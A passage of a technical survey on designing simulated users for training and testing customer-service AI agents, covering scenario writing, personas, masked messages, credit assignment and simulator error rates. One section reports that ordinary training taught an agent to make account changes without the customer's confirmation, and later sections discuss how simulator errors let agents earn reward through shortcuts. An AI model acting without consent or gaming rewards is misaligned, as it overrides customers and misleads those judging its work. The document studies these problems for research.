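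Such an exact comparison requires a single correct outcome, which the published example seems to lack. A company director wants to add a business-class flight under $500 and a hotel at "around $250" to an existing trip. The printed database lists no flights for sale and no hotel prices, so the agent apparently has to enter a flight code and two prices that the instruction doesn't determine. If the key contains a hotel at $250, an agent that enters $240 would fail.

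The same instruction also reveals that directors don't need approval for flights under $500, a rule the agent is supposed to work out from the rule book. It includes the director's user ID and the trip number too, but those are less of a problem, since a real employee could know both.

The instruction also tells the director not to mention the hotel until the agent has summarised the bookings and offered more help. This rewards an agent for checking whether the customer needs anything else. However, an agent that books the flight correctly and says goodbye will fail without any sign that there was a second request.

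Despite these flaws, the tasks are evidently useful for both imitation and reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 40.7% on τ²-bench before training, 62.7% after imitating about 3,000 conversations based on the tasks, and 79.5% after reinforcement learning with a simulated user. A version trained only by imitation, on 20,000 conversations, reached 77.5%. Zeng and colleagues compare these scores with those of other systems, but the training recipes differ as well as the tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from exploring a live database.

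### Taking goals from real conversations

Another approach starts with records of what people have asked. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) used a language model to extract a general intent from each of 199,249 conversations. For its reinforcement-learning data and test set, it also had the model list the user's sub-goals. A further step made these vaguer, because they were often too specific for anyone to guess from the general intent.

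Logs can contain turns that a scenario writer would be unlikely to invent, such as the last one in a conversation in the extraction prompt. The user asks about the marketing of Ocado, an online grocer, then its strengths, weaknesses and threats, and finally how Airbnb has met the United Nations' sustainable development goals. Logs also preserve people's spelling and phrasing, and show which requests are common.

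However, summarising a conversation can remove details that a task needs. The extraction prompt in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) includes a user who wants a train from Boston to New York on Monday morning because of a business meeting at 11. The prompt gives as the correct output a one-line scenario that keeps only the train booking and the two cities. This may be enough for studying how simulated users behave, but it doesn't determine which train an agent should book.

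Even a perfect summary would leave gaps. A transcript doesn't normally include the state of the company's database, so there is nothing to compare the result with. It also omits whatever the person didn't say, such as a fallback they never needed. Some requests are reactions to the old assistant, as when the train passenger asked about Monday trains again after the chatbot said it couldn't book tickets. Real records also contain personal data, which a company may not be able to use for training.

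LOGIGEN has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It makes scoring easy and can produce difficult cases in large numbers, but the method doesn't show whether real customers would make these requests. Its simulated users ask only for things already known to be possible. Winata and colleagues similarly limit their simulated users to attributes that the domain's data supports, so that the tools can satisfy every request, but real customers will sometimes ask for things that aren't in the data.

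*SAGE* (2025) generates goals from a list of what the agent can do, then combines each goal with relevant business information and a user profile. This tests every listed capability but misses requests that the company didn't plan for.

Scenarios can also be built from existing questions with known answers. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) makes each question the final request in a conversation and has a model write the earlier requests that lead up to it. The original checker can then score the agent's last action reliably, but the earlier requests are still invented.

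A company with its own records may do best to combine the approaches by taking common requests from the logs, recreating them in a synthetic database, and running them to obtain the answer key.

### From database to finished instruction

Yusuf Rossi's exchange is a convenient example because Yao and colleagues printed every version of the keyboard and the thermostat in the shop's database. He has a full-size keyboard with an RGB (multicoloured) backlight and wants the same thing with clicky switches. These are the closest matches:

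| Clicky keyboard | Price | In stock |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size, RGB backlight | $231.58 | No |
| Full-size, white backlight | $244.91 | Yes |
| Full-size, no backlight | $269.16 | Yes |
| 80% size, RGB backlight | $237.48 | Yes |

The shop lists three thermostats that work with Google Home, but only the black one is in stock. The intended answer is the full-size keyboard with no backlight and the black thermostat, exchanged together. A careless writer might produce this:

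> You are Yusuf Rossi, postcode 19122. You want to exchange the keyboard in order W2378156 for a clicky one and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The full-size clicky keyboard with RGB backlight is sold out, so take the closest alternative. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so ask for both exchanges in a single request.

The instruction leaks two facts to Yusuf. He couldn't know what is sold out, and if he announces it, the agent doesn't need to check. He also shouldn't know the shop's rule about exchanges, because remembering it is one of the main difficulties of the agent's task. In the transcript from Yao and colleagues, the agent exchanges the keyboard first, Yusuf agrees, and the thermostat exchange then fails. Giving him the rule would have prevented the mistake, but the agent would have learned nothing about applying it.

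"The closest alternative" is ambiguous because each of the three keyboards in stock differs from Yusuf's ideal in one feature, and the white one is over $24 cheaper than the intended answer. The instruction also omits the payment method. Both replacements cost less than the originals, so Yusuf is due a $16.63 refund, and the answer key specifies a credit card. The original τ-bench instruction doesn't name a payment method either, which is safe only if he has just one on file.

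The repaired version separates the parts:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Reason for contact | Your order has arrived, and two of the items aren't what you need. |
| Goal | Get a full-size clicky keyboard with RGB backlight, and a thermostat that works with Google Home. |
| Constraints | You want both exchanges settled together. Any price difference goes to the credit card you paid with. |
| Fallback | If your preferred keyboard is unavailable, you want a full-size clicky one with no backlight. |
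| You know | Your name is Yusuf Rossi, your postcode is 19122 and your order number is W2378156. |
| You don't know | The stock, the item numbers or the shop's exchange rules. You can't remember your email address. |
| Disclosure | Mention the fallback only after the agent says your first choice is unavailable. Give the payment method when asked. |

Yusuf still wants everything settled together, which may help an attentive agent, but a customer could want that without knowing the rule. The instruction also keeps his phrase "Google Home". The database lists the thermostat under "Google Assistant", so the agent has to connect the two.

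Four checks would catch the faults in the first version and the most likely errors in the answer key:

- **Solvable:** Run the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database. The exchange tool rejects items that are out of stock, so this would expose a key containing the sold-out keyboard. Barres and colleagues also confirm, for their automatically generated tasks, that the problem remains unsolved until the last required action.
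- **Unique:** List every outcome that satisfies the instruction and the shop's rules. "The closest alternative" leaves three keyboards, and the repaired fallback leaves one. The same check should cover the payment method.
- **Spoiler-free:** Look for tool names, item numbers, shop rules and results of lookups. For anything suspicious, ask whether the agent could skip a step if the customer read it aloud.
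- **Within the user's knowledge:** For each fact, ask how the customer could have learned it. Then go through the questions that the agent must ask, and make sure the instruction either answers them or marks the answer as unknown.

A model can do some of this work. *ARGUS* (2026) uses one model to convert a written scenario into a structured user profile and a list of tasks. A second model checks the result against the original and can send it back, for up to five attempts. This check only tests whether the structured version matches the scenario, so any leak in the original would carry over. But a missing payment method may be easier to notice in a list than in a paragraph.

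Success rates are less reliable as an automatic filter. NVIDIA drops scenarios in which all 16 conversations had the same outcome, which removes many impossible tasks and some that give the answer away. But when an ambiguous instruction has two equally likely outcomes, a good agent succeeds about half the time, so the scenario easily passes the filter. Agents trained with GRPO also learn most readily from groups with mixed results, so an ambiguous task can look ideal for training.

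## Varying personas and making users harder

A scenario instruction specifies what a customer wants, but customers can ask for the same thing in very different ways. By default, a simulator writes like one patient, articulate person. Builders therefore vary the persona in each scenario, hoping that an agent trained with many kinds of people will cope with more of them.

### What a persona changes

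Yusuf Rossi could differ from the default in style, typing in lower case with no punctuation. He could be less patient and threaten to leave after the third question. He could know less because he has lost his order number. Part of his message could also fail to reach the agent, as on a bad phone line.

These differences call for different responses. Style shouldn't matter much to a competent agent, but if Yusuf is impatient, the agent needs to be quick. If he has lost his order number, the agent must find the order through his account, but if the line cut out while he was giving the number, the agent can ask him to repeat it. An experiment that changes all of these at once can't show which one made the agent fail.

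Persona prompts often change several things at once. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated airline customers the writing styles of real people and examined conversations that failed as a result. In one task, the customer normally named two reservations to cancel. A terse version told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another task, the customer had to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a hesitant version agreed to the cancellation straight away. The personas should have affected only how the customers wrote, but they also changed the information the agent received and what the customer did.

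Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether a prompt can change one trait alone. They described a simulated user as fond of risk or averse to it, then asked about something unrelated, such as which colour of phone case the user would pick. The colour choice shifted with the attitude to risk, even when the prompt said the user had no colour preference. With such statements included, 37.7% to 76.3% of the unrelated choices still shifted by more than 15 percentage points across five open models and 477 constructed decision problems. Stating a definite preference, such as a liking for muted colours, cut the share to 3.6% or less.

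These figures come from choices between two options, so they may not carry over to conversations. Still, they suggest that a builder should give a definite value to any trait that could affect the task. However, in one model, a definite preference on the unrelated trait weakened the effect of the intended trait by 18%.

### Directives that models exaggerate

Some τ-bench scenarios include emotional directives, such as "You are extremely distraught". Given that line, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. Zhu and colleagues call this exaggeration directive amplification and found that its strength depends on the model. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 514 characters without the directives and 1,218 with them, and its rate of frustrated words rose from 2.1% to 16.7%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

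When Zhu and colleagues used a language model to remove the directives, the agent's average success in retail rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, with gains for all six simulator models. Airline success barely changed. The language model may have removed some of the task's real difficulty along with the theatrical behavior. But the retail result also raises a concern for training, because an agent could spend much of its practice on theatrical behavior that no customer would produce.

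Their alternative is to copy real people. They built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, each with up to 15 commands and examples from the person's own messages. One command tells the simulator to use "hmm" when hesitating, and the examples show how that person does it, which helps stop the simulator from overdoing the trait. A judge model compared simulated users with the real people on five aspects of behaviour. Profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%, although writing style matched only 26.2% of the time.

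With these profiles, the agent's average success fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to realistic friction, but the evidence is weak. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5, and the scores without a persona seem to come from single runs. A single run of 50 airline tasks has a standard error of about seven points. The largest loss occurred when gpt-oss-20b played the user, and Zhu and colleagues report that this model ignores persona instructions entirely.

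### Difficult customers who still state their goal

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, used separate modules to add four difficult behaviours to a cooperative simulator:

- **Unavailable services:** A model adds requests to the goal that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
- **Tangents:** The customer brings up personal interests and complains if the agent ignores them.
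- **Impatience:** The customer may become abusive or threatening when the agent reports a failure, or when it hasn't finished despite having all the facts. The probability rises with each trigger.
- **Incomplete utterances:** The customer writes extremely short messages or sends them half-finished.

A tracker records which parts of the goal the customer has conveyed. If a message breaks off before giving a detail, the tracker marks that detail as unsent so that the customer gives it later. A second module keeps the customer from leaving while the agent still has something to do. After the conversation, another model checks that the agent received everything it needed, and the program reruns any conversation that fails the check.

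The table shows success rates in percent on 157 τ-bench tasks, averaged over four attempts.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Tangents reduced success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users, across five agents and two benchmarks. Part of this drop comes from the limit of 30 steps per conversation, because small talk and complaints use up steps. Impatience has a similar effect on agents that keep apologising. A real customer might allow more or less time than the 30-step limit does.

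Combined behaviours were harder still. On MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 92.7% with cooperative users, 89.3% with tangents and 88.2% with incomplete utterances, but 76.1% with both. Shim and colleagues used separate modules to simulate these behaviours. When they only described the same two behaviours in the prompt, the users were much easier to handle, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 87.6%.

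They also tested whether training with difficult users helps. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to imitate successful MultiWOZ conversations, either with cooperative users only or with cooperative and difficult users in equal proportions. The average success rate over all five kinds of user was 78.8% with cooperative training and 86.9% with the mixture. Most of the gain came from users who asked for unavailable services, where success rose from 61.2% to 85.7%. Success rose from 73.0% to 78.4% with users who gave incomplete utterances, and slightly with cooperative users. The test used the same user behaviours as the training, so it doesn't show that the agent would cope with a new kind of difficulty.

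### Personas fitted to real customers

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) searched for personas that resemble recorded customers, instead of choosing the difficult behaviours by hand. Their method, Persona Policies, uses a program that writes several personas for each task. The simulator plays each persona in a full conversation, and a language model then edits the program based on the scores. This repeats for up to 70 rounds.

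The scores depend on 19 features of the user's messages, such as words per turn and how often the user pushes back. A classifier estimates how likely each conversation is to come from a person. Another score measures coverage of the range of real customers:

coverage = max( 0, 1 − min( 1, err / 2d ) )

Here err is the average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, plus the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one. The constant d is the average distance between real conversations. A simulator that produced ten copies of one convincing customer would score well on the classifier but poorly on coverage.

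In retail, the default simulator scored 0.11 for human-likeness and 0.05 for coverage. Asking a model for ten personas in a single prompt gave 0.29 and 0.10, while the evolved program reached 0.78 and 0.60. Real customers scored 0.95 and 0.61. The evolved program gave its simulated users concrete habits, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. Difficult behaviour emerged even when the search began with only cooperative traits, so it probably reflects the recordings. In a blind test, people judged 80.4% of the evolved program's users to be human, compared with 80.0% of real users and 46.5% of default ones.

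Chopra and colleagues then trained two copies of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to imitate successful conversations. They trained one copy on conversations with the default simulator only, and the other on the same amount of data from a mixture of default users and Persona Policies. On four difficult simulators from another research group, training on the mixture improved success by a relative 17% in retail and 8% across airline and retail.

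They also tested the two agents directly with people, in a small trial of 239 live chats with 36 participants. The agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other, and took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%. If the chats were split evenly between the agents, chance could easily explain the seven-point gap in success and might just explain the drop in unwanted actions. A comparison within tasks was more encouraging, with the agent trained on the mixture having about twice the odds of success.

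A simulated customer that looks human may still not behave sensibly in the task. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compares several simulation methods with 483 human conversations in which GPT-5.2 was the agent. The paper's own method, calibrated user embeddings (CUE), converts a recorded conversation into a vector that describes how the user behaves. A small decoder turns the vector into written instructions for any simulator model. Another model generates new vectors, so CUE can create new users without a recording of each one.

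To train the decoder, a language model compares each real user's replies with those that four simulators would have written, which reveals habits common to simulators. It also compares the user with other people, to preserve what is distinctive about that user. The table shows how many percentage points each method was from the human results for two simulator models. The "user-caused" columns compare the share of failures that a reviewing model attributed to the user.

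| Persona method | GPT-5.4 Mini: success rate | GPT-5.4 Mini: user-caused | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: success rate | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: user-caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 9 | 8 | 21 | 12 |
| Persona Policies | 22 | 32 | 34 | 67 |
| RealUserSim | 11 | 44 | 32 | 62 |
| CUE | 9 | 10 | 12 | 6 |

CUE and RealUserSim had one advantage in the comparison because they received information about the actual customer, while Persona Policies received only the task. But both older methods made users cause far more of the failures, and training would penalise the agent for those failures. When Llama 3.1 8B played the user, using no persona came closest to the human success rate, so CUE isn't always an improvement. Kantharuban and Mueller used CUE to test agents, and its value for training them is unknown.

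### Hiding part of the user's message

*Not Every User Says It All*, by Bao, Zhang and colleagues, alters the simulator's messages after they are written, so only what reaches the agent changes. A program splits each reply into sentences and, with probability p (0, 0.2 or 0.4), replaces each sentence with "[inaudible]". It never hides the opening message or the marker that ends the conversation. If Yusuf gives his order number in one sentence and asks for a refund in another, the agent may receive only the refund request. The simulator still sees the full reply, so it continues as if the agent had received the number.

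Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with GRPO at each of the three values of p and tested every agent at all three. They used τ²-bench retail and ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. They also tried a mixture of the values and a curriculum in which p rose from 0 to 0.4 over eight passes through the data. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in percent.

| Trained with | τ²-bench, p = 0 | τ²-bench, p = 0.2 | τ²-bench, p = 0.4 | ToolWOZ, p = 0 | ToolWOZ, p = 0.2 | ToolWOZ, p = 0.4 |
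|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| p = 0 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| p = 0.2 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| p = 0.4 | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Mixture | 51.0 | 44.1 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
| Curriculum | 52.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 75.4 |

Hiding sentences during testing lowered the score of the agent trained at p = 0 by more than ten points on both benchmarks. Training with hidden sentences hardly reduced this loss. At p = 0.4, the agent trained that way scored 2.0 points lower than the agent trained at p = 0 on τ²-bench and 0.2 points higher on ToolWOZ. The mixture did best, leading by 3.2 points on ToolWOZ, but three training runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points.

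The 2-billion-parameter model gave no clearer support. Training at p = 0.2 improved its ToolWOZ score under the same masking by 5.7 points, again within the spread between runs. The mixture and the curriculum lowered its score with complete messages by 9 to 11 points. Noise could have hidden a benefit of a few points. However, the evidence that fixed masking harmed the larger model on τ²-bench is fairly strong. Across several checkpoints, 22 of 24 comparisons with normal training were negative, by 7.2 points on average.

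Bao and colleagues found that getting the agent to ask more questions had little effect on its success. When they told it in its prompt that replies might be incomplete, it asked for missing information five times as often after a masked turn, but success on ToolWOZ rose by only 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 for the trained one.

They then copied 150 ToolWOZ conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued each copy in different ways. Restoring the original reply raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, but asking after every masked message recovered only 12%. A later audit confirmed that 105 of the conversations had lost a required booking detail, and in those, asking once recovered 25% of the gain. Telling the agent which fields were missing hardly helped,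 so an agent needs to notice the gap and also use the information.

Normal training also taught the agent a worse habit, which was making changes without the customer's confirmation. When masking hid the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with complete messages, it went ahead 78% of the time. The agent had no reason to wait because the state check doesn't penalise a correct change that the customer hasn't confirmed.

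### Comparing turns in the same situation

Bao and colleagues propose STAGPO, a method for giving credit to single turns. Before each action, the agent writes a short hidden note recording what the task requires, which details are missing, and how it has recently used tool calls to try to fill them in. A program reduces the note to a key, such as "booking a restaurant; area, food and party size known; last search returned results". The key omits the actual values, so turns from attempts with different details can share a key.

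If at least three attempts reach the same key, STAGPO compares what followed:

G(i,t) = γ^(T_i − t) · R_i

A(i,t) = A_episode(i) + ( G(i,t) − mean G of the matching turns ) / σ

Here R_i is the reward of attempt i, T_i is its last turn and γ is 0.95, so earlier successes count for more. A_episode is the usual GRPO advantage, and σ is the standard deviation of the task's rewards.

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, which gives σ = 0.5 and episode advantages of +1 and −1. Three attempts reach the restaurant situation without knowing the day. Two ask for the day and succeed three and five turns later, so their G is 0.86 and 0.77. The third books without asking and eventually fails, so its G is 0 and the mean of the three is 0.54. The total advantages are about 1.63 and 1.46 for the two questions and −2.09 for the premature booking.

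The smaller model, trained and tested at p = 0.4 on ToolWOZ, reached 76.8% with STAGPO, compared with 72.0% for GRPO and 74.0% for InfoPO. The larger model reached 81.5%, compared with 74.8% for GRPO and 77.9% for InfoPO. On τ²-bench, the smaller model scored 40.6%, compared with 24.0% for GRPO, but the larger model beat the mixture by only one point.

STAGPO models first imitated 33 of their own successful conversations, which complicates the comparison with GRPO. Without that step, the smaller STAGPO model scored 67.1% on ToolWOZ, below GRPO. When GRPO also began with that step, its score fell to 62.5%, so grouping the turns helped the smaller model when both methods had the same start. Writing the notes without grouping the turns gave 60.1%.

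For the larger model, most of the improvement seems to come from the imitation step. After that step, models trained on complete messages scored 80.6% at p = 0.4 with ordinary GRPO and 80.8% with STAGPO. Training STAGPO with masked users added only 0.7 points. These are single runs, but they give little reason to hide messages during training.

### When variety helps

Other developers report better results from training under imperfect conditions. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined ambiguous user instructions with faulty tool results and found gains under both noisy and clean conditions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a similar approach at Meituan, with large gains under noise and equal or slightly better scores without it. Both changed the tools as well as the simulated users, so it is unclear how much of the improvement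 came from the users.

The schedule may explain part of the disagreement. Meituan increased the noise only once the model coped with the current level, whereas the masking curriculum increased p with each pass regardless of progress. The type of difficulty may also matter, since an agent can often detect and retry a failed tool call, but a missing preference may leave no trace in the database until the final check.

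How the agent learns probably matters more. Shim et al. and Chopra et al. trained agents to imitate successful conversations, so the agents had an example of how to respond to each difficult customer. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to find a good response itself. Harder users make successes rarer, and when the user causes the failure, a good response may not exist.

The difficulty also has to require a skill the agent has not already learned. In the MultiWOZ experiment, the extra training helped most with declining impossible requests, which an agent trained only with cooperative customers never practices. Asking a customer to repeat a lost order number is not a new skill, because the trained agent on τ²-bench already did so in 76% of cases, and the customer nearly always supplied the number.

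Variety is therefore most likely to help when an agent could succeed with a difficult user but hasn't yet learned how. A drop in success during training doesn't mean the practice is useful. Nobody has compared imitation and reinforcement learning on the same difficult users, so it's unclear how much each explanation matters.

### Sampling personas without breaking the task

For a shop like Yusuf's, the evidence suggests this procedure:

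1. **Separate the persona from the task.** Put the goal, facts and fallbacks in one block of the prompt and the manner of speaking in another. Zhu and colleagues give the scenario control over what the customer says and the persona control over how. State any trait that could change the outcome, such as whether Yusuf will accept a white keyboard.
2. **Sample from real behaviour.** Use commands with examples from customer records, in roughly the proportions in which those customers appear, and set some personas aside for testing. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, draw a new persona for each training conversation, while *MIMESIS* trains the simulator itself to behave in varied ways.
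3. **Keep the persona fixed within a GRPO group.** If one attempt has a helpful Yusuf and another a hostile one, the advantages partly measure which Yusuf the agent got.
4. **Test each combination before training.** Run a strong agent several times with no persona and then with the persona. If it succeeds only without one, read the failures and decide whether the agent or the customer caused them. Remove or repair combinations in which the customer changes the goal, invents facts or refuses to give a necessary detail.
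5. **Check what the customer disclosed.** A tracker like the one in the non-collaborative simulator can find missing information, but it needs to respect hidden goals. If it makes Yusuf state every remaining fact before he leaves, he will reveal his fallback even to an agent that never mentioned the missing keyboard. It should enforce only the facts that the agent has asked for or that the conversation has triggered.
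6. **Continue checking during training.** Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, save a conversation midway and resume it with a different user reply that should keep the same intent. A judge found that 25.27% of these replies missed the intent, compared with 28.12% of the simulator's original ones. Even ordinary simulated users therefore need checking.
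7. **Test on ordinary users too.** Compare the result with an agent that had the same amount of training with default users, using several training runs of each. Include the personas set aside earlier and, if possible, some real customers.

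## Keeping the simulated user to its instructions

A simulated user with a clear scenario and a sensible persona can still fail to follow its instructions. Training then penalizes, or sometimes rewards, the agent for the user's mistake.

### Kinds of error

The errors fall into six broad types. The examples use Yusuf Rossi's exchange.

| Error | Example | Effect on the reward | Can the agent recover? |
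|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten constraint | Yusuf never says the thermostat must work with Google Home | Good work counts as a failure | Rarely, because it doesn't know anything is missing |
| Invented fact | He makes up an email address | Usually none | Usually, by asking for something else, but not if he invents a preference |
| Leaked goal | He gives his fallback in the first message | Success comes too easily | There is nothing to recover from |
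| Changed mind | He accepts a refund instead of an exchange | Good work counts as a failure | No, because doing what he asks produces the wrong database |
| Role switch | He offers to check the stock for the agent | Wasted turns, sometimes a failure | Sometimes, by steering him back |
| Malformed output | He mixes a command with ordinary text | None, unless it ends the conversation | Usually |

A simulated user damages the reward most when it forgets a constraint, changes its mind or leaks information. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) categorizes the failures in about 50 conversations with two small simulators. In 33%, the simulator forgot or confused part of its goal, for example by returning two items when it should have exchanged one of them. In another 23%, it contradicted its instructions, for example by making up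 credit card details it was not supposed to have. Most of the rest involved stopping at the wrong time or running out of turns.

When two language models talk to each other, one sometimes drops its assigned role and mirrors its partner. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured this across more than 2,500 conversations in *Echoing*. The rate reached 70% for some combinations of model and domain, and the problem appeared mainly in conversations of seven or more turns. Requiring a structured response at certain points reduced the rate to 9%.

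### The τ²-bench audit

Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete, and as benign otherwise.

| Simulator errors | Airline (100 conversations) | Retail (50) | Telecom (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue structure | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Missing constraint | 11 | 4 | 0 |
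| Ungrounded reference | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Premature termination | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | 47 (47%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |
| **Critical** | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |

The 11 structural errors in retail broke turn-taking rules and were mostly harmless, as were the two ungrounded references, in which the customer invented or misstated a detail such as the payment method. Most of the critical errors came from missing constraints and premature stops. In one airline conversation, the customer should have asked for a human agent when the outbound flight was unavailable, but told the agent to look for another flight.

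Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the user's tools, which limit what the simulator can do. With 50 conversations in each domain, chance could easily explain the difference between three critical errors and six, but probably not the difference between eight errors and 20.

The audit's definition of "benign" also includes errors that help the agent. These matter in training because they let the agent earn a reward without doing the difficult part of the task. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested one GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users and found that 24.4% of its successful conversations failed a check of the user's behaviour. When the user departed from its goal, the success rate fell by 51.5 points on average, so that error does affect the reward. The most common error affected it least. In one successful telecom conversation, the customer said it was turning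 off airplane mode but never did.

*ARGUS* reports that with five other simulation methods, the simulated user broke its instructions at least once in 48% to 61% of successful conversations. In one conversation, the simulated user was supposed to ask for an expensive hotel and, if there were several, choose the cheapest of them. It never asked for an expensive hotel and just picked the cheaper of two hotels, which happened to be the right one, so the conversation received full marks on the state check.

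### Why errors favour short conversations

Suppose each user turn has a 2% chance of an error that spoils the episode, and the agent does everything right. The probability that a conversation with n user turns survives is

P(n) = (1 − 0.02)^n

The simulated user keeps to its instructions throughout 90% of 5-turn conversations and 74% of 15-turn ones. If a large GRPO group contains equal numbers of both, the mean reward is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.38. The short conversations then have an average advantage of +0.22 and the long ones −0.22, although the agent made no mistakes in either. Training therefore favours short conversations, even though length is not part of the reward rule.

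This also penalizes questions. Each extra turn multiplies the chance of success by 0.98, so a question raises the average reward only if it improves the agent's own chance of success by more than about 2%. A confirmation that prevents one wrong exchange in every 100 conversations would lower the average reward, even if the shop would gladly accept the extra turn.

The 2% figure is assumed but plausible. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found four incorrect replies among 312 from its simulated user, or 1.3%. At that rate, if every incorrect reply spoiled its episode, the survival rates would be 94% and 82%. In the τ²-bench audit, 12% of retail conversations had a critical error, which is also about 1.3% per turn if the average conversation had ten user turns. Small simulators probably make more errors.

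The rate is unlikely to stay constant through a conversation. Role switches come late, and *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators followed their instructions less reliably as the number of steps grew. Both would make long conversations riskier than the formula implies. Leaks, however, reward longer conversations. If Yusuf has a 2% chance of revealing his fallback in each turn, an agent will hear it in 10% of five-turn conversations and 26% of 15-turn conversations. An agent could therefore learn to stall, although it seems more likely to learn to hurry if most errors cause failures.

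### Tracking the goal

Repeating the instructions is the simplest remedy, but it can make the simulator less likely to follow them. When Teja and colleagues repeated the full goal at every turn, the share of workflows that the simulator followed correctly fell from 72.6% to 64.2%. Other methods also record what the simulated user has already done.

Mehri and colleagues use a language model to split the user's goal into tasks, requirements, preferences, facts about the user and rules of behaviour. After each turn, a model updates the status of each part. A task can be incomplete, attempted or complete. "Attempted" means that the user did enough but something outside its control, such as an agent error, prevented completion. A rule of behaviour starts as "aligned" and changes permanently to "misaligned" if the user breaks it. The simulator sees the updated list before it writes its next message.

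Without any training, this raised the average success rate across the parts of the goal by as much as 5.4 points, from 81.8% to 87.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on airline tasks. But Gemma 3 27B fell from 83.0% to 73.9% on a harder set of booking tasks. Training the simulator brought larger gains, of up to 14.1 points. The tracker also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 85.7% of statuses overall but on only 72.7% for rules of behaviour, which simulators break most often. It also takes a lot of computation, since a goal with eight parts needs eight extra model calls per turn.

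*ARGUS* instead brings back the agenda stack of the 2007 simulators, but a language model updates it, using only four commands: push, pop, modify and wait. For Yusuf, a conversation might go like this:

1. The stack starts with one task, the exchange of both items. His fallback is stored with it but inactive.
2. The agent asks for his postcode. The model pushes "give postcode" onto the stack, and a second call writes the reply.
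3. The agent finds his account, so the model pops that item.
4. The agent says that no keyboard meets all his requirements. This activates the fallback, and the model modifies the task to accept one with no backlight.
5. The agent confirms that it has made the exchange. The model pops the task, and Yusuf can leave.

While the agent is still working and needs nothing from him, the model chooses "wait" and the stack stays the same.

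The paper compares this design with other methods on a fidelity score, which combines 12 yes/no checks of the simulated user's behaviour. The table gives retail results with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the user.

| Method | Calls per user turn | Fidelity score | Agent's success rate | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1 | 73.1 | 50.4% | $0.0024 |
| Check each message and retry | 2 or more | 76.8 | 55.4% | $0.0052 |
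| Check and rewrite | 2 or more | 70.5 | 52.8% | $0.0057 |
| Goal-state tracking | 2 or more | 63.1 | 44.6% | $0.0260 |
| ARGUS | 2 or more | 91.3 | 64.4% | $0.0123 |

Simulating the user for a training run of 33,000 conversations, like MUA-RL's, would cost about $80 with an ordinary prompt, $410 with ARGUS and $860 with goal-state tracking.

Some of ARGUS's gain comes from better instructions. With a 30-billion-parameter model, ARGUS raised the retail score from 65.1 to 85.6. Giving the ordinary simulator the same structured goal and matching rules raised it to 78.0 with no extra calls during the conversation, so a builder should probably try that first.

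ARGUS also leaves many errors in place. Across the models tested on retail tasks, constraint violations, including leaks, fell from 44.8% of conversations to 21.7%, but failures to follow "if this, then that" instructions, such as Yusuf's fallback, fell only from 13.7% to 11.7%. On airline tasks, the 235-billion-parameter model's fidelity score rose from 75.1 to 87.0, while the agent's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. Fewer shortcuts for the agent might explain the drop, but the paper doesn't test this.

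### Plans for long workflows

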